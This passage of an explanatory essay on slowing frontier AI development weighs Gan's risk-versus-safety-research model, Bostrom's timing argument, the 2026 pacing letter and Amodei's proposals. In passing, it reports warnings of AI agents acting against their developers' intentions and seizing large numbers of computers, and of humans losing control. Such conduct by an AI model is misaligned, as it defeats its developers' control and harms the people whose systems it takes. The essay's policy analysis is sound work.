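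His scenario takes its main figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It begins when AI can do all software engineering and ends when AI beats top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk that humans permanently lose control. Three quarters of that risk comes in the last three months. The ceiling is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies.

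Without safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. Even if a company used all its computing power for this, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole reduction would take about 17 months. The company has 30 months, the 18 of normal development plus the 12 of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can meet the ceiling in time.

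Gan then looks for a plan that works. The company stops improving its AI for a year and puts all its computing power into safety research. Its computing power doubles every six months, so after a year it has four times as much. It can then develop its AI at the original speed with 12.5% of its computing power instead of 50%, and use the rest for safety research.

Both promises hold under this plan if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers get nothing for the first 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. The loss is that small only because services grow so quickly that most of the value comes in the later years.

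With better evidence, customers would lose less value for the same level of safety. If a regulator could be sure that safety research was at least as productive as Gan assumes, the company could pause for seven and a half months and keep serving customers afterwards. Customers would lose 4.1% of the five-year value, and the risk would again be 8%.

The 75% is a judgment, and many people would put it much lower. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. The first plan could still be worthwhile with a lower starting risk. If the risk at full speed were 5%, the plan would reduce it to about 0.3%. By the break-even rule, that reduction would justify losing 13% of five years' services if the harm from the catastrophe were more than about three times the value of those services, as the harm from human extinction surely would be.

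Uncertainty about safety research is a bigger problem for the plan. Nobody has measured how much a month of this research reduces the danger. Gan assumes that lessons from today's AI will still apply to much stronger systems. If half of that knowledge became useless, the plan would need safety research to be more productive than he initially assumes. He also assumes that the company will obey the rules and that outside assessors can measure the risk, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

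### The cost of delaying superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that delay also leads to deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and ageing, and a superintelligence that shared human goals might be able to prevent most of those deaths. Bostrom, a philosopher who has long warned about the dangers of superintelligence, compares developing it to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die.

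He begins with a simple calculation. Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would live for about another 1,400 years. Suppose also that launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone. Launching it then increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the original 40, the limit would be 33%.

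Waiting may make the launch safer, so Bostrom doesn't conclude that anyone should accept a 97% risk today. People in his model have a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, so when the risk from AI is fairly low, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it cuts that risk by more than about 2.5 percentage points. The longest waits make sense when safety improves at a moderate rate, because a short wait is enough if it improves very fast and waiting is mostly pointless if it hardly improves. In most of the cases he considers, the longest waits last less than ten years.

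He adds that researchers will probably learn fastest once they have the actual system to study. He therefore recommends reaching the capability quickly and then pausing for some months, or perhaps a few years, before deployment, which resembles a hold on a finished model. Gan tested whether a later pause works better and found a noticeable benefit only if stronger AI made safety research more productive and earlier lessons also lost much of their value. Even then, the best-timed pause cut the risk by only 3 points more than an immediate one.

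Bostrom's figures also apply only to superintelligence. The 13-day hold on GPT-5.6 would have led to 13 more days of those deaths only if it delayed superintelligence by 13 days, and there is no evidence that it did.

The economist Charles Jones considers how long humanity should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. At 1% a year, the risk adds up to 33% over 40 years. According to Bostrom's summary of Jones's 2024 paper, the answer depends heavily on how much extra wealth is worth to people who are already rich. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, growth remains a reason to keep running the AI. If each doubling adds half as much as the last, the first provides half the benefit of unlimited wealth, so there is soon little left to gain. Jones also found that people should accept much more risk if AI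 reduces deaths from other causes.

Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) had already reached a similar conclusion with a simpler calculation. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. He also worried that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

The main reply is that Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. If humanity could otherwise survive for a million years, a year's delay loses a millionth of its future, so the delay would be worthwhile even if it cut the risk of extinction by just over one in a million. Bostrom used this kind of reasoning in 2003 to show that very long delays could be justified. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes a warning that the paper leaves out this perspective and that other important factors would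 affect the best date.

Another reply is that people care about more than maximising their expected years of life. Bostrom concedes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once, and the optimal wait in his calculations is longer when he allows for this. Many people also care about their children and humanity's survival, and wouldn't accept a large risk to both for a chance to live for centuries. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" under present circumstances.

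### The pacing proposals of 2026

In late July, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories wanted the means to slow AI down if that became necessary, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but they weren't asking for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

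This request is easier to justify than a hold because customers lose nothing until someone uses the tools. It could be worthwhile even to someone who thinks a slowdown will probably never be needed.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for developers to improve their models more slowly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his argument that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. Like Gan's plan, this argument depends on how productive safety research is. Amodei is optimistic about that productivity because today's models give researchers so much to study, but he offers no measurement of it.

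He also warned that within 6 to 12 months, powerful AI agents acting against their developers' intentions could take over large numbers of computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the damage were $500 billion, a one-month delay that cost $2 billion would break even by cutting the probability of such an incident by 0.4 percentage points.

Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with government help where competition law hinders this. Democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones, while restricting China's access to advanced chips so that democracies kept their lead during a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he rejected the idea that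 building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers can change the odds. Gan's model and Bostrom's timing model both allow for this, since the risk in each falls as safety research progresses.

Gan describes more specific proposals from the AI Futures Project. One would cap the risk each company creates at 1% a month. Another would make companies reserve 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research. A third would pause improvements to the best models and use all computing power to serve customers. The last two would delay better models but could give the public more use of existing ones. Anthropic, which spent at most 27% of its computing budget on paying customers in the first half of 2026, could relax its usage caps considerably under either rule.

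Elon Musk endorsed pacing but interpreted it differently. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. The public would then wait longer without getting most of the protection against loss of control, because companies would keep training and using stronger models internally.

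### Objections to pacing

A company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both be better off cooperating, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. This is why Amodei wants companies to coordinate and why the employees appealed to the government.

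Mark Zuckerberg's suggestion that the industry doesn't need a general slowdown makes sense if the main danger is misuse by the public, since each company can delay a model's release until its safeguards are ready. But delaying release doesn't prevent accidents during training, and a company can't count on its competitors to be as careful.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't think AI companies should decide how fast to develop it. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, called for everyone to slow down. Karpf allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but a limit on progress could protect Anthropic's lead whatever his motives were. This is a reason for governments to write the rules, but it doesn't show that the current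 pace is safe.

The White House objected to pacing because it wants to stay ahead of China. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The same administration had restricted two American models in June, but this is at least partly consistent with its objection to pacing. The order against Fable 5 was meant to keep a powerful model from foreigners while American companies continued to develop better ones, whereas pacing would slow those companies down.

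China didn't welcome the proposal either. Alberto reports that Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". This is understandable, since Amodei wanted to restrict China's access to chips while asking for its cooperation. The reaction also makes his third step less likely to succeed.

The strength of the White House's objection depends partly on the size of the American lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. If that is right, the United States could keep its lead through a short pause, but not through the several years that some of Bostrom's cases call for. If the lead is much smaller, even a short pause without an agreement would risk losing it.

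### Numbers and values

Some of these disagreements would shrink with better measurements, but others would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts.

| Question | Kind of disagreement | What could help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Can attackers get a similar model elsewhere? | Numbers | Tests of rival models, and evidence of which ones attackers use |
| How much do defenders repair during a hold? | Numbers | Dates on which they installed patches |
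| How quickly does safety research reduce risk? | Numbers | A reliable way to measure the risk, which doesn't exist yet |
| How soon could China catch up? | Numbers | Comparisons of models and computing power |
| Do future generations count as much as people alive today? | Values | Moral argument |
| How much risk may a company impose on people who never agreed to it? | Values | Laws and elections |

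Amodei and Zuckerberg seem to disagree mostly about numbers. If accidents during training were clearly common and getting worse, Zuckerberg would have much less reason to rely on holding back finished models. Amodei's case for slowing down would lose most of its force if an extra year of safety research achieved little.

Evidence would do less to settle the argument over Bostrom's paper. An 80-year-old with cancer and a parent of young children could accept the same estimate of the risk and reasonably want different launch dates. Bostrom acknowledges that old and sick people have more reason to hurry than people who are young and comfortable. Any launch date derived from a model depends on an assumption about whose interests should count for more, and the model can't be used to justify that assumption.
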